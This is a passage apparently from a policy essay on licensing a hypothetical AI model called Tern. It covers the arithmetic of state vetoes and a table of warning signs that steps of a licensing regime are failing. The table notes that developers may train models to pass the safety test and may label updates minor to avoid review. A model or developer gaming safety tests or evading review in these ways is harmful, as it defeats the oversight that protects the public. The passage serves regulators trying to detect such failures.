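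A majority rule suits a shared danger better, but it would hardly ever matter if refusals were rare and unconnected. Even if each state had a 40 per cent chance of refusing, 26 or more would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. The rule matters more when many states object for the same reason, such as new evidence that the test is unreliable. It should probably also account for population, since 26 small states could represent a minority of the people at risk.

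The arithmetic is very different for the building that houses Tern, because the developer needs only one willing host, as the builder of a waste repository does. If each of 50 towns has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.5 per cent. A national override would change the odds, but the body with that power would then make the real decision.

### Signs that a step is failing

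An authority could check for these signs every year. Most of them need only records that it should already keep.

| Step | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Choosing what needs a licence | Many new models fall just below the threshold, or the authority first learns of a dangerous model from the news. |
| Testing | Almost every model passes. With Tern's figures, about 11 per cent should fail, so a much lower rate suggests that developers are training models for the test or that testers have relaxed it. |
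| Making the safety finding | Developers resubmit a model without significant changes until it passes, or the authority treats two similar tests as independent evidence. |
| Making the public-interest finding | Estimates of harm repeatedly fall just below the break-even point, or the value placed on a death changes between similar applications. |
| Limiting discretion | Developers change a model's political answers or offer unrelated promises while an application is pending. |
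| Deciding on time | The queue keeps growing, small developers withdraw, or licences arrive after better models have replaced the ones under review. |
| Running a limited release | The trial ends on the planned date whatever it has found, or the number of users grows without a new decision. |
| Using a state veto | A state refuses for reasons outside the statute, or drops a safety objection after receiving money. |
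| Using an opt-out | People in a state that has refused the model use it about as much as people elsewhere. |
| Supervising after approval | The developer describes every update as minor, or the authority has no recent evidence that it could suspend a model quickly. |
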